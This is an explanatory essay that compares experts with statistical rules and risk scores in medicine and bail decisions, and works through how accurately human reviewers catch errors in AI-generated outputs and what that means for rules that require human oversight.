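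These studies show that experts can know things that no one has written down. They are weaker evidence of experts' accuracy, because such research usually identifies experts by their reputation among colleagues and doesn't test them against a formula. Interviews about memorable incidents also can't establish how often a nurse suspected an infection in a healthy baby. Once the researchers had written the signs down, someone could have put them into a points score, as Dawes and colleagues would recommend.

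As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt he understood each new candidate. He and Klein spent several years on a joint article, published in 2009, expecting to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions people need to develop reliable intuition.

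The environment has to be regular enough to provide valid cues, which are signs consistently related to what will happen. A building that is about to collapse probably gives some warning. There are probably no such cues to the future price of a share, because traders would already have acted on any public sign of it. An environment can be regular even when outcomes are uncertain, so poker players can learn to recognise good bets although they will lose many of them.

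People also need long practice with quick and clear feedback. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under conditions that can be specified. An expert's confidence is no substitute for these conditions, since people can feel just as sure of a bad intuition as of a good one.

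On this account, the formulas in the older comparisons won mainly because the outcomes were hard to predict. Formulas detect weak cues and use them consistently, which people find hard. Kahneman and Klein add that formulas also have a large advantage when the right answer is nearly always obvious, because people's attention lapses. Experts should therefore do best relative to formulas when outcomes are moderately predictable.

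### A physician, a parole board and a checker of drafts

An emergency physician partly meets the two conditions. Kahneman and Klein consider medicine a fairly regular environment, and a physician who suspects a heart attack may have a troponin result within hours. But she may not learn what happened to a patient she sent home unless he comes back to the same hospital. She is likely to be better at recognising who is seriously ill now than at predicting who will become ill next month. Kahneman and Klein call such unevenness "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. In a 1992 review they cite, the psychologist James Shanteau listed physicians and nurses both among the professions where experts do well and among those where they do badly.

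A parole board meets neither condition well. Even the formula in the Pennsylvania study predicted only a little of what happened after release, so the available cues were weak. Feedback comes months or years later, and the board gets none about the prisoners it does not release. Shanteau's list of professions with poor performance includes court judges, clinical psychologists and college admissions officers, who have similar problems.

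Someone who checks AI drafts all day gets plenty of practice but may not learn much from it. Kahneman and Klein didn't consider this job, so applying their conditions to it is an extrapolation. Some errors have a valid cue, such as a drug that appears in the draft but not in the patient's record. Others may have no visible cue in a fluent text, and a new version of the system may make different errors from those she has learned to spot. If she approves a bad draft, she hears nothing unless somebody later traces the harm back to it, and she also hears nothing when she approves a good one.

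A clinician's bedside skill may be less help when she reviews an AI system's description of a patient, because recognising a sick patient and recognising a faulty description of one could be different skills. Kahneman and Klein also cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. Their article is often a good argument for trusting experts, but it gives little reason to assume that this clinician will catch the system's errors.

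### Physicians against rules in diagnosis

If medicine is fairly regular, physicians should perform well compared with formulas, but the older evidence is mixed. In the review by Grove and colleagues, formulas had some of their largest advantages on tasks involving throat infections and gastrointestinal disorders. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found a much smaller gap in diagnosis alone.

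The reviewers collected 31 studies of 13 conditions, in which a rule and clinicians had classified the same patients. Each rule came from a statistical analysis and had to be tested on different patients from those used to build it. The reviewers recorded how many patients each method cleared (classified as free of the disease) and what share of those patients actually had it. Their counts for the 46 comparisons work out as follows.

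| Disease among cleared patients | Patients cleared | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Less with the rule | Fewer with the rule | 2 |
| Similar | More with the rule | 9 |
| Similar | Similar | 17 |
| Similar | Fewer with the rule | 10 |
| More with the rule | More with the rule | 2 |
| More with the rule | Similar or fewer with the rule | 6 |

No rule did better on both measures. The clinicians did better on at least one measure and no worse on the other in 16 comparisons, and the rules did so in nine. "Similar" means only that chance could explain the difference, which can easily happen in a small study. One of the ankle studies had 18 patients, three of whom had a fracture.

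Sanders and colleagues think the differences mostly reflect the threshold each method uses to classify a patient as ill. Designers who want a rule to miss almost no ill patients set its threshold low, so it also flags many healthy patients for tests. Clinicians have thresholds too, but they seldom state them, and their thresholds vary between clinicians and from day to day.

A 2005 study in their review illustrates the effect. It followed 607 emergency patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), 61 of whom had one. The researchers compared the physicians' verdicts with the Wells score, a points score for this condition, at two thresholds.

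| | Physicians | Wells score, positive from 2 | Wells score, positive above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients cleared | 73% | 54% | 74% |
| Embolisms found, out of 61 | 33 | 48 | 36 |
| Cleared patients with an embolism | 6.3% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Sensitivity | 54% | 79% | 59% |
| Specificity | 76% | 57% | 78% |

With the lower threshold, the score finds 15 more embolisms than the physicians but sends many more healthy patients for tests. With the higher one, its results are almost the same as the physicians'. The score ranks the patients in the same order at both thresholds. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 130 for the physicians and to 136 and 137 for the score, a small difference with only 61 embolisms. The two methods are therefore about equally good at telling ill patients from well ones, though someone who saw only the middle column might call the score safer or more wasteful. They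 are not independent, because the Wells score includes the physician's opinion on whether another diagnosis is less likely than embolism, and that opinion was also the physicians' verdict in this study.

A clinician's threshold can also depend on what is at stake. In one ankle study, doctors would have spared 62% of patients an X-ray, compared with 24% for the Ottawa ankle rules, a checklist for deciding who needs one. But the doctors probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray anyway. In a French randomised trial, where the doctors' decisions determined who got an X-ray, emergency physicians ordered one for 99.6% of patients, and using the rules reduced this to 79%. Experts' judgements on paper may be a poor guide to what they do when they are responsible for the result.

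Experts can outperform a score for reasons other than where its threshold is set. In a 2013 study of 405 patients with a suspected clot in a deep vein, physicians had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 89%, compared with 62% and 72% for the score. Moving the score's threshold would have raised its sensitivity or specificity only by lowering the other, so the physicians were better at recognising the clots.

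The review's evidence is too weak for either side to rely on heavily. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Researchers who calculated a rule's result afterwards may have known the diagnosis, which would favour the rule. But many clinicians filled in a structured form before giving their opinion, which may have made them more accurate than usual. Half of the studies didn't report how experienced the clinicians were. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a statistician's online notebook, raises the possibility that a rule that doesn't help a good clinician could still help a bad one, and average results would hide this.

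In five of the comparisons, clinicians could see a rule's result and depart from it, so these bear more directly on who should have the last word. In a 1987 study of 830 patients with suspected appendicitis, surgeons who had seen a score operated on all 256 patients who had the disease. The score alone would have missed a tenth of them, with about as many false alarms. This may overstate the surgeons' accuracy, since an inflamed appendix that recovered without surgery could have gone uncounted. Physicians who had access to the Geneva score, a rule for pulmonary embolism, also found more of the embolisms than the score did (89% against 72%), again without more false alarms. In the same study, the physicians' results did not differ clearly from those of the Wells score.

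In the other two comparisons, the clinicians' freedom seems to have led to extra tests. Among 1,002 patients with a suspected deep-vein clot, family doctors with access to a rule cleared 21%, while the rule cleared 50%. Either way, 1.4% of the cleared patients had a clot. Paramedics checking for neck injuries cleared 38% of patients and their rule cleared 43%, and neither missed an injury.

None of the studies compared clinicians who had the rule with clinicians who didn't, so the surgeons might have done equally well without their score. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care*, later gathered 27 randomised trials comparing care with and without a diagnostic rule. Most of the trials were at high or uncertain risk of bias. But these trials measure the effect of introducing a rule. To find out whether clinicians should be free to overrule it, researchers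 would have to compare the clinicians' final decisions with the rule's recommendations for the same patients.

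## The case that checking an AI's output is a different task

In the studies where clinicians could overrule a score, they had the patient in front of them and a single number to consider. A physician who reviews an AI system's work may instead read a finished note without seeing the patient. People who hold the third view think this changes the task, because she is deciding whether an existing answer is wrong rather than predicting an outcome.

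Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, illustrate the difference with a forensic analyst who is looking for a suspect in thousands of files. Working alone, she asks whether a given person is a match. Once software has proposed a match, she also has to ask whether to trust the software. Benk and Miller argue that the two questions blend, so the proposal changes how much evidence she wants before she agrees.

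If checking an AI's output is a different task from unaided judgement, then neither formulas' good record against clinicians nor clinicians' skill at the bedside shows how well clinicians check AI outputs.

### The steps of a check

Suppose the smoker with chest pain has described his symptoms to an AI system by text. In its note, the system attributes the pain to heartburn and records that exertion doesn't bring it on. But in the transcript, the man mentions that the pain started while he was carrying shopping upstairs, which suggests a heart problem. The reviewer must complete five steps to correct the note.

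She begins by reading the note, but she may skim it or miss the line about exertion because it is buried in a long paragraph. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists reasons people miss relevant cues, including poor interfaces, too little time, lapses of attention, low motivation and gaps in training.

Next, she decides whether to open the transcript. The note is fluent and heartburn is plausible, so she has little reason to suspect an error until she has looked. If she opens every transcript, she loses much of the time the system was supposed to save.

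Then she has to compare the note with the transcript. She can check a false statement against the transcript, but an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. If the system never asked about exertion, the transcript won't help either.

Finding the discrepancy doesn't give her the right diagnosis, so she also has to come up with another one. She must think of angina with heartburn already in mind, and she may replace one wrong answer with another. Her clinical skill probably matters most here, because this step is closest to what she does with her own patients.

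Finally, she decides whether to change the note. She may leave an error in place because she doubts herself or wants to avoid the follow-up call that a change would require. She may also misread the transcript of a patient who really does have heartburn and change a correct note.

A reviewer can do fairly well at every step and still leave most errors uncorrected. Suppose she reads every note, opens the transcript for 70% of the wrong ones, spots the discrepancy in 75% of those, thinks of the right diagnosis in 85% of what remains, and then makes the change 90% of the time. She corrects only about 40% of the wrong notes.

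### The arithmetic of review

That 40% is her catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that are correct after review. Her false-change rate is the share of correct outputs that are wrong after review. If the AI's accuracy is p, the catch rate is c and the false-change rate is f, then the correct outputs after review are the ones that were correct and stayed so, p(1 − f), plus the ones she fixed, (1 − p)c:

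**accuracy after review = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c**

Subtracting p gives the change in accuracy due to review, (1 − p)c − pf. Review therefore lowers accuracy whenever f is greater than c(1 − p)/p. The table shows the results when a reviewer with a catch rate of 40% and a false-change rate of 3% checks 1,000 outputs from each of two systems.

| | AI is 90% accurate | AI is 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
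| Wrong outputs before review | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs she corrects | 40 | 8 |
| Correct outputs she makes wrong | 27 | 29 |
| Accuracy after review | 91.3% | 95.9% |
| False-change rate above which review lowers accuracy | 4.4% | 0.8% |

She works equally well in both columns, but the better system has fewer errors for her to fix and more correct outputs for her to damage. At these rates, she improves any system less than about 93% accurate and worsens any that is more accurate. Even if she caught every error, a false-change rate of 3% would lower the 98% system's accuracy to 97.1%.

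A reviewer can also make the AI irrelevant by substituting her own answer whenever the two differ. Suppose there are two possible answers, and she is right 85% of the time regardless of what the AI produced. Then c is 0.85, f is 0.15, and accuracy after review is 85% however good the AI is. To improve on a system that is 90% accurate, she has to know when to keep its answer instead of her own.

The rates in the table are hypothetical, and real rates may change as systems improve. The remaining errors may be harder to see, or so rare that the reviewer stops looking for them, which would lower c. She may also learn to make fewer changes, which would lower f. Measuring f is also difficult. The share of g-AMIE's diagnoses that physicians' edits made worse isn't a false-change rate, because some of those diagnoses may already have been wrong.

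### When errors have different costs

The formula weights all errors equally. To weight them differently, let A be the harm avoided when the reviewer corrects a wrong output, and B the harm done when she spoils a correct one. Leaving aside her time, review is worthwhile if (1 − p)c × A is greater than pf × B. A therefore has to be at least 3.7 times B for the 98% accurate system, but only about 0.7 times B for the 90% accurate one.

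Suppose the 98% accurate system's mistakes all send home people who are having heart attacks, while the reviewer's false changes all keep healthy people in hospital overnight. If missing one heart attack is as bad as ten unnecessary nights, her eight corrections do as much good as preventing 80 unnecessary nights, and her 29 false changes add 29. Her review is then well worth having, even though it lowers accuracy by about two percentage points.

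The conclusion about the 90% accurate system can also reverse. If the system's mistakes are all unnecessary nights in hospital and the reviewer's false changes all send home patients who are having heart attacks, she saves 40 nights but does harm equal to 270 nights. Real reviewers will make a mixture of these errors. Reviewing also takes time. At five minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 83 hours.

### Ironies of automation

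The idea that monitoring a machine is a peculiar job predates AI review. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discusses operators in process plants and, in some examples, on flight decks. A company automates a process because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. If the decisions follow fully specified rules, a computer can make them faster, and with more variables, than the operator can check in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should decide which results to accept. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the operator had been given an "impossible task".

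Bainbridge also thought that monitoring erodes the skills it depends on. Operators retain knowledge by using it and learn from seeing the effects of their actions. The operators monitoring plants in her day had mostly run them by hand before, and she worried that they were relying on skills that later generations would never acquire. The same could happen to physicians if they learned medicine mainly by approving notes, though that is an extrapolation from control rooms. Requiring operators to do something doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, since Bainbridge notes that people made to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

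Her argument is strongest where the reviewer would have to repeat the machine's judgement, as with a diagnosis or a forecast. It is weaker where the reviewer can check a statement against the patient's record, which does not require better judgement than the machine's. The reviewer can also usually stop and reread, unlike a plant operator. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) restates the irony for AI systems, including some used in medical diagnosis, but also points to cases in which operators did identify a system's errors.

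Bainbridge proposed that the computer make decisions using methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. In the smoker's note, each statement might link to the transcript line it is based on. This would make it easier to compare the note with the transcript, but the reviewer would still have to decide to do so.

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews experiments on two problems that researchers had usually studied separately. Complacency is insufficient monitoring of an automated system. Automation bias is accepting an automated output that the available evidence should have led one to reject. The paper proposes a single model of both, based on attention. Complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once, and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A busy reviewer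 who doesn't open the transcript may therefore be giving her attention to work that won't get done without her, rather than being lazy or unskilled.

### Review as signal detection

Signal detection theory was developed for problems such as deciding whether a faint sound was present. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to finding errors in AI outputs. They distinguish a reviewer's sensitivity, or how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, from her response bias, or how readily she reports an error given the same evidence. They count unfair outputs as errors, though a reviewer can only detect unfairness once someone has chosen a standard of fairness.

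The distinction matters because a reviewer can catch more errors simply by changing more outputs, so neither quantity can be worked out from the catch rate alone. In the standard version of the theory, each output seems wrong to her to some degree, and she changes any output that seems more wrong than her threshold. Her impressions of correct and wrong outputs follow two overlapping bell curves, and sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks. If there are only two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong one corrects it, the reviewer in the table has a d′ of about 1.6. If she keeps that sensitivity but moves her threshold, her results change as follows.

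| | Changes outputs readily | As before | Changes outputs very rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 70% | 40% | 7% |
| False-change rate | 13.5% | 3% | 0.1% |
| After review, if the AI is 90% accurate | 84.9% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| After review, if the AI is 98% accurate | 86.2% | 95.9% | 98.0% |

Telling this reviewer to be more vigilant would make her results worse with either system if it only lowered her threshold. With the 98% accurate system, even the best threshold would raise accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points. To raise it further, she would need better evidence or more skill at recognising errors.

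Benk and Miller tested whether seeing a recommendation changes how much evidence people need to reach a conclusion. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some saw a recommendation pre-generated by GPT-4, and others could explore the evidence without a recommendation. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 70%. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to conclude that the theme was present, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

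The shift is a problem if the two kinds of error do different harm, as a false accusation and a missed suspect do. But the study is only indirect evidence about review. It concerns the threshold for finding a theme, not an AI error, and the participants were laypeople solving word puzzles.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Beyond AI advice*. They reanalysed ten datasets from studies published between 2019 and 2024, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI systems are therefore old, and one was a simple word-counting classifier. In one arrangement, people received the AI's answer as advice and made the final decision. In the other, which the researchers simulated from people's unaided answers, a person and the AI answered separately, and a second person who hadn't seen either answer decided when they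 disagreed.

The tie-breaking arrangement was more accurate by about 4.5 percentage points on average. When the AI was right and the person had disagreed with it, advised people switched to its answer 34% of the time, while tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people did better, rejecting its answer in 80% of disagreements, compared with 47% for tie-breakers. Tie-breaking was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

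Berger and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling good advice from bad and also underuse advice, giving the AI's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. This supports the third view, since people performed differently when solving a problem than when responding to an answer. But the people who received advice already had their own answer to defend. Many reviewers see the AI's answer first, and they could easily make the opposite mistake and accept too much.

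Some findings suggest that the two skills are not completely separate. People who were more accurate alone were also more accurate with advice. This may be mostly because they tended to keep their own answers, which were already better. Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in how strong and weak performers used the advice.

### Rules that require a reviewer

Many governments already require human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems and names automation bias as a danger. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I.

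Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks such rules rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee an algorithm's decisions. He surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found that they took this for granted, though the evidence gave little reason to believe it. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. He would rather require agencies to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

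Green repeated his doubts in 2025, in comments to the *Financial Times* about systems such as Gmail's spam protection. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that he said reviewers have many cases and little time, and may not be good at judging whether to ban an account. A policy that requires a reviewer but doesn't require measuring her catch rate and false-change rate could be lowering accuracy without anyone knowing.

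One reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable. Someone refused a benefit may also want a person to hear her objection. These are reasons to keep a human reviewer even if the review makes decisions slightly less accurate.

The reply is more convincing for appeals than for routine approval. Someone who appeals tells the reviewer where to look and may supply private information, so the reviewer doesn't have to find the error alone. But appeals reach only the errors that people notice and object to, and the smoker has no reason to appeal if he goes home believing he has heartburn.

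Holding reviewers accountable for routine approvals is harder to defend if they have little chance of finding the errors. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to a process doesn't in itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. A physician who approves a hundred notes in a shift can be blamed for the one that was wrong, but the hospital chose the system and decided how much time she had to check the notes.

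## Do experts improve on a rule when they overrule it?

People who want experts to make the final decision believe that experts' overrides reflect information the rule lacks. In the 1990s Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated such overrides from ordinary inconsistency. Economists have since come closer to doing so, mostly by studying bail decisions in the United States. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, often with a risk score and a recommendation to consult.

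### Nobody learns what the jailed would have done

Suppose a rule recommends releasing 100 defendants, and the judge releases 88 of them and jails 12. If 11 of the 88 miss a court date or get arrested again, the rule was wrong about those 11. But nobody can say whether the judge was right about the other 12, because they had no chance to miss court or be rearrested while in jail. This is the selective-outcome problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. It also affects lending and hiring. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

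Guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released doesn't help much in comparing judges with a rule. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined the records of 62 bail judges, assuming first that every jailed defendant would have behaved well and then that every one would have behaved badly. Depending on the assumption, from 0% to 98% of the judges did worse than the rule.

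Random assignment of judges narrows the range. Many courts assign cases by rota, so a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants on average. The lenient judge therefore releases some people the strict judge would have jailed, which shows how those people behave when free.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares a model's choices with those of strict judges in New York City bail cases. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. A model can select the ten riskiest of the lenient judges' 90 for hypothetical jailing. Because all 90 were actually released, the researchers know how the remaining 80 behaved and can compare them with the 80 released by strict judges.

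Their best-known figures come from a broader simulation, in which the model chose among all defendants. The model cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court. For defendants whom judges had jailed, the researchers filled in outcomes from released defendants with similar records. This overstates the model's benefit if the judges had good reasons for jailing people that the records don't show. The researchers also assumed that judges should care only about the outcome the model predicts and would follow its recommendations.

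### Lay people against a risk score

Laboratory studies avoid the problem of missing outcomes by using past defendants whose later behaviour is known. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) asked people recruited online to predict reoffending from short descriptions of real defendants. The participants were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts.

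Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found that people predicted about as well as the rules when they saw only a few facts and learned after each case whether they had been right. Without that feedback, or with more facts about each defendant, the rules did better. Judges usually have more facts and little feedback, which resembles the conditions in which people did worse. But the participants weren't judges, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that such experiments simplify the information a real judge has.

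The scores also leave plenty of room for improvement. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial scores, compared with 0.81 for the HEART score in the Dutch chest-pain patients. An expert with useful information that a score leaves out should be able to improve on its predictions.

### Scoring the overrides of 62 judges

Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges improve on a risk score when they overrule it. They studied 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city that adopted pretrial risk scores before most of the country. The score adds up points for facts such as age, criminal record and current charges. Each defendant gets a grade from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. The rule recommends jail only for people with a 6 for new arrests, about 16% of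 cases. Judges released 54% of these people anyway and jailed 12% of those the rule would have released.

High-risk defendants whom judges released against the recommendation missed court or were rearrested 14.8 percentage points more often than low-risk defendants released in line with it. This doesn't show that the judges were wrong, because a judge may agree with the score about who is riskier but accept more risk than its designers did. Similarly, the two thresholds for the Wells score cleared different numbers of patients without changing how the score ranked them.

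The researchers therefore compared each judge with the rule at her release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if she had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who had only moved the threshold would match the rule exactly, so any difference comes from defendants she ranked differently. The table shows the calculation for an invented judge with 100 defendants.

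| | Judge | Rule, at the judge's release rate |
|---|---|---|
| Released by both | 70 | 70 |
| Released by only one of them | 10 | 10 |
| Misconduct among the 70 | 8 | 8 |
| Misconduct among the 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Misconduct rate among all 80 released | 15% | 12.5% |

This judge freed ten people whom the rule would have jailed, and jailed ten whom it would have freed. This resulted in two extra cases of misconduct. But in real data nobody can observe the 2 in the right-hand column, because the judge kept those ten people in jail.

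To estimate the rule's misconduct rate, the researchers took all defendants with scores up to a given cut-off. Each judge had seen a similar sample of these defendants, but some judges had released nearly all of them and others fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those she released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. The line's value there estimates the misconduct rate if the whole group were released. For the defendants whom the rule recommended releasing, this estimate was 13.8%. The researchers repeated the process for other cut-offs to estimate the rule's misconduct rate across the range of the judges' release rates.

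On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the rule at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the rule when they overruled it, and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the journal version of their paper.

The 90% figure is fairly robust. It barely changed when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the points score. When they replaced the points score with a machine-learning model, 95% of judges did worse than the model.

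The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges would have had less misconduct if they had released the same number of defendants at random, but this more startling claim is less secure. The range of uncertainty is about 41% to 97%. The claim also depends on an estimate that the misconduct rate would be 14.7% if every defendant were released, compared with 15.9% among those the judges actually released. For both figures to be right, the 17% of defendants who stayed in jail would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%. Another method of extrapolation gives 13.5% for the release of every defendant, which implies an implausibly low rate of about 2% for those who were jailed.

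The judges in this city also had less information than an emergency physician does. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions. The report also contained most of their private information, such as details of the charge, the defendant's address and notes from a pretrial services officer. The study provides little evidence about what judges might learn by talking to defendants. It may be a better guide to reviewing an AI system's output, which also often means reading a file about someone the reviewer hasn't met.

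Some of the overrides may not have been intentional, because the researchers counted defendants who couldn't pay their bail as jailed, even if the judge had expected them to pay.

### What the better judges did differently

Luck alone doesn't explain the differences between judges. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half to predict how much worse than the rule the judge would do. For each percentage point of predicted shortfall, the judge did about 0.69 points worse in the later half.

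Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups to find out why some did better. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to pick out the best 10%, so the stronger group contains every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the rule was below 90%. As a group, these judges had 1.5 points less misconduct than the rule, while the weaker group had 3.5 points more. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated because the researchers used the same cases to sort and compare the judges.

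The two groups overruled the score about equally often, at similar points on the scale and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, a law degree and prior work as a prosecutor made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. The researchers suggest that police work may encourage fast decisions, but they don't claim this explains the finding.

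They then built a model of each group's decisions using only the facts that went into the score, much as psychologists do in bootstrapping. The two models had almost identical misconduct rates, but the stronger judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. In lens-model terms, the stronger judges seem to have had unmodelled knowledge, while the weaker judges mostly added inconsistency.

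Weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct very well. They were more willing to release people for whom the officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, which does predict it. But when the researchers added the facts in the report to their models, those facts accounted for only about 1.0 of the weaker judges' 3.5 points and almost none of the stronger judges' advantage, so it remains largely unclear what the stronger judges knew.

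Stronger and weaker judges differed more clearly in how they reacted to an irrelevant event. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a person arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Such a case has almost no bearing on the next defendant. Over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points on average, while the stronger judges' rate didn't change detectably. A chart in NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), shows the weaker judges' rate at its lowest two shifts after the hearing, about 12 points below normal. Across all judges, the extra strictness fell mainly on people whom the rule recommended releasing. It also fell mainly on non-white defendants, whose release rate dropped by 10 points, while the rate for white defendants barely changed.

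The stronger judges also attached different conditions to release. They were 9.9 points less likely to require money bail, and more likely to require supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. Angelova and colleagues see this as evidence that they made better use of what they knew about defendants' needs. But treatment and supervision may also have prevented some misconduct, in which case these judges may have been better at reducing risk than at predicting it.

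In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones reported giving less weight to race when deciding whether to require money bail, and more to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford. Judges' survey answers about race may not match what they do, but this answer agrees with the court records.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A score might improve a judge's decisions even if her overrides are poor, because she may follow it in cases she would otherwise have got wrong. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points score based on age and criminal history. The study randomized whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation in 1,891 first-arrest cases. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets people go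 without a deposit.

The researchers counted two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who is then arrested for a new crime, and cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but randomisation lets the researchers estimate how much more common it is in one group than the other, because the share of people who would stay out of trouble without cash bail should be the same in both, apart from chance. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the judge gives signature bonds to 600 who stay out of trouble in one group and to 580 in the other. She must then have required unnecessary cash bail from 20 more people in the second group, however many in each group would have stayed out of trouble without it.

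When the judge didn't see the recommendation, the decision differed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, and neither kind of error changed significantly. Nor was there evidence that the judge had overruled the right recommendations. Imai and colleagues had analysed the same trial in 2023 and found little overall effect on judges' decisions or arrestees' later behaviour, according to Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

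Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that, if the PSA had decided alone, it would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail, with no clear reduction in releases followed by a new arrest. The judge does clearly better than the PSA if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. The PSA was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. Llama 3, an older open-weight language model given the same facts, also recommended too much cash bail.

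This result is compatible with the finding that 90% of judges do worse than a rule, because the two studies tested different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations at the threshold its users had set, which was stricter than the judge's. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the threshold to match each judge. A judge could therefore be right to reject many of a harsh rule's recommendations and still be worse than the rule at telling who is riskier. The Wisconsin results are provisional, since they cover about 40% of the trial's cases and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method.

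### Overrides with other motives

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, but sentencing has several aims, so it is harder to say when an override is a mistake. *Algorithmic risk assessment in the hands of humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines the introduction of risk scores for felony sentencing in Virginia. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Judges also used the scores less over time, and the expected gains in public safety didn't appear.

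A judge who is lenient towards a high-risk 19-year-old may be underestimating the risk of reoffending. Or she may accept the prediction but think that young people are less to blame for what they do, or that a long sentence would do them more harm. Measuring how accurately she predicts reoffending can't show whether she is right about blame or harm.

Fear of blame is another motive. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a June 2011 change to Kentucky's bail system. Judges already received each defendant's predicted risk. After the change, they also received a recommendation not to require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Decisions without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%, although the predictions stayed the same. If judges cared only about information on risk, the recommendation should have had no effect.

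Albright's explanation is that judges had less blame to fear, because the legislature would share it if a defendant released on its advice committed a violent crime. Judges may also have inferred from the recommendation what the legislature wanted, which could have changed their decisions even if they didn't fear blame. Either way, they changed their decisions without learning anything new about the defendants.

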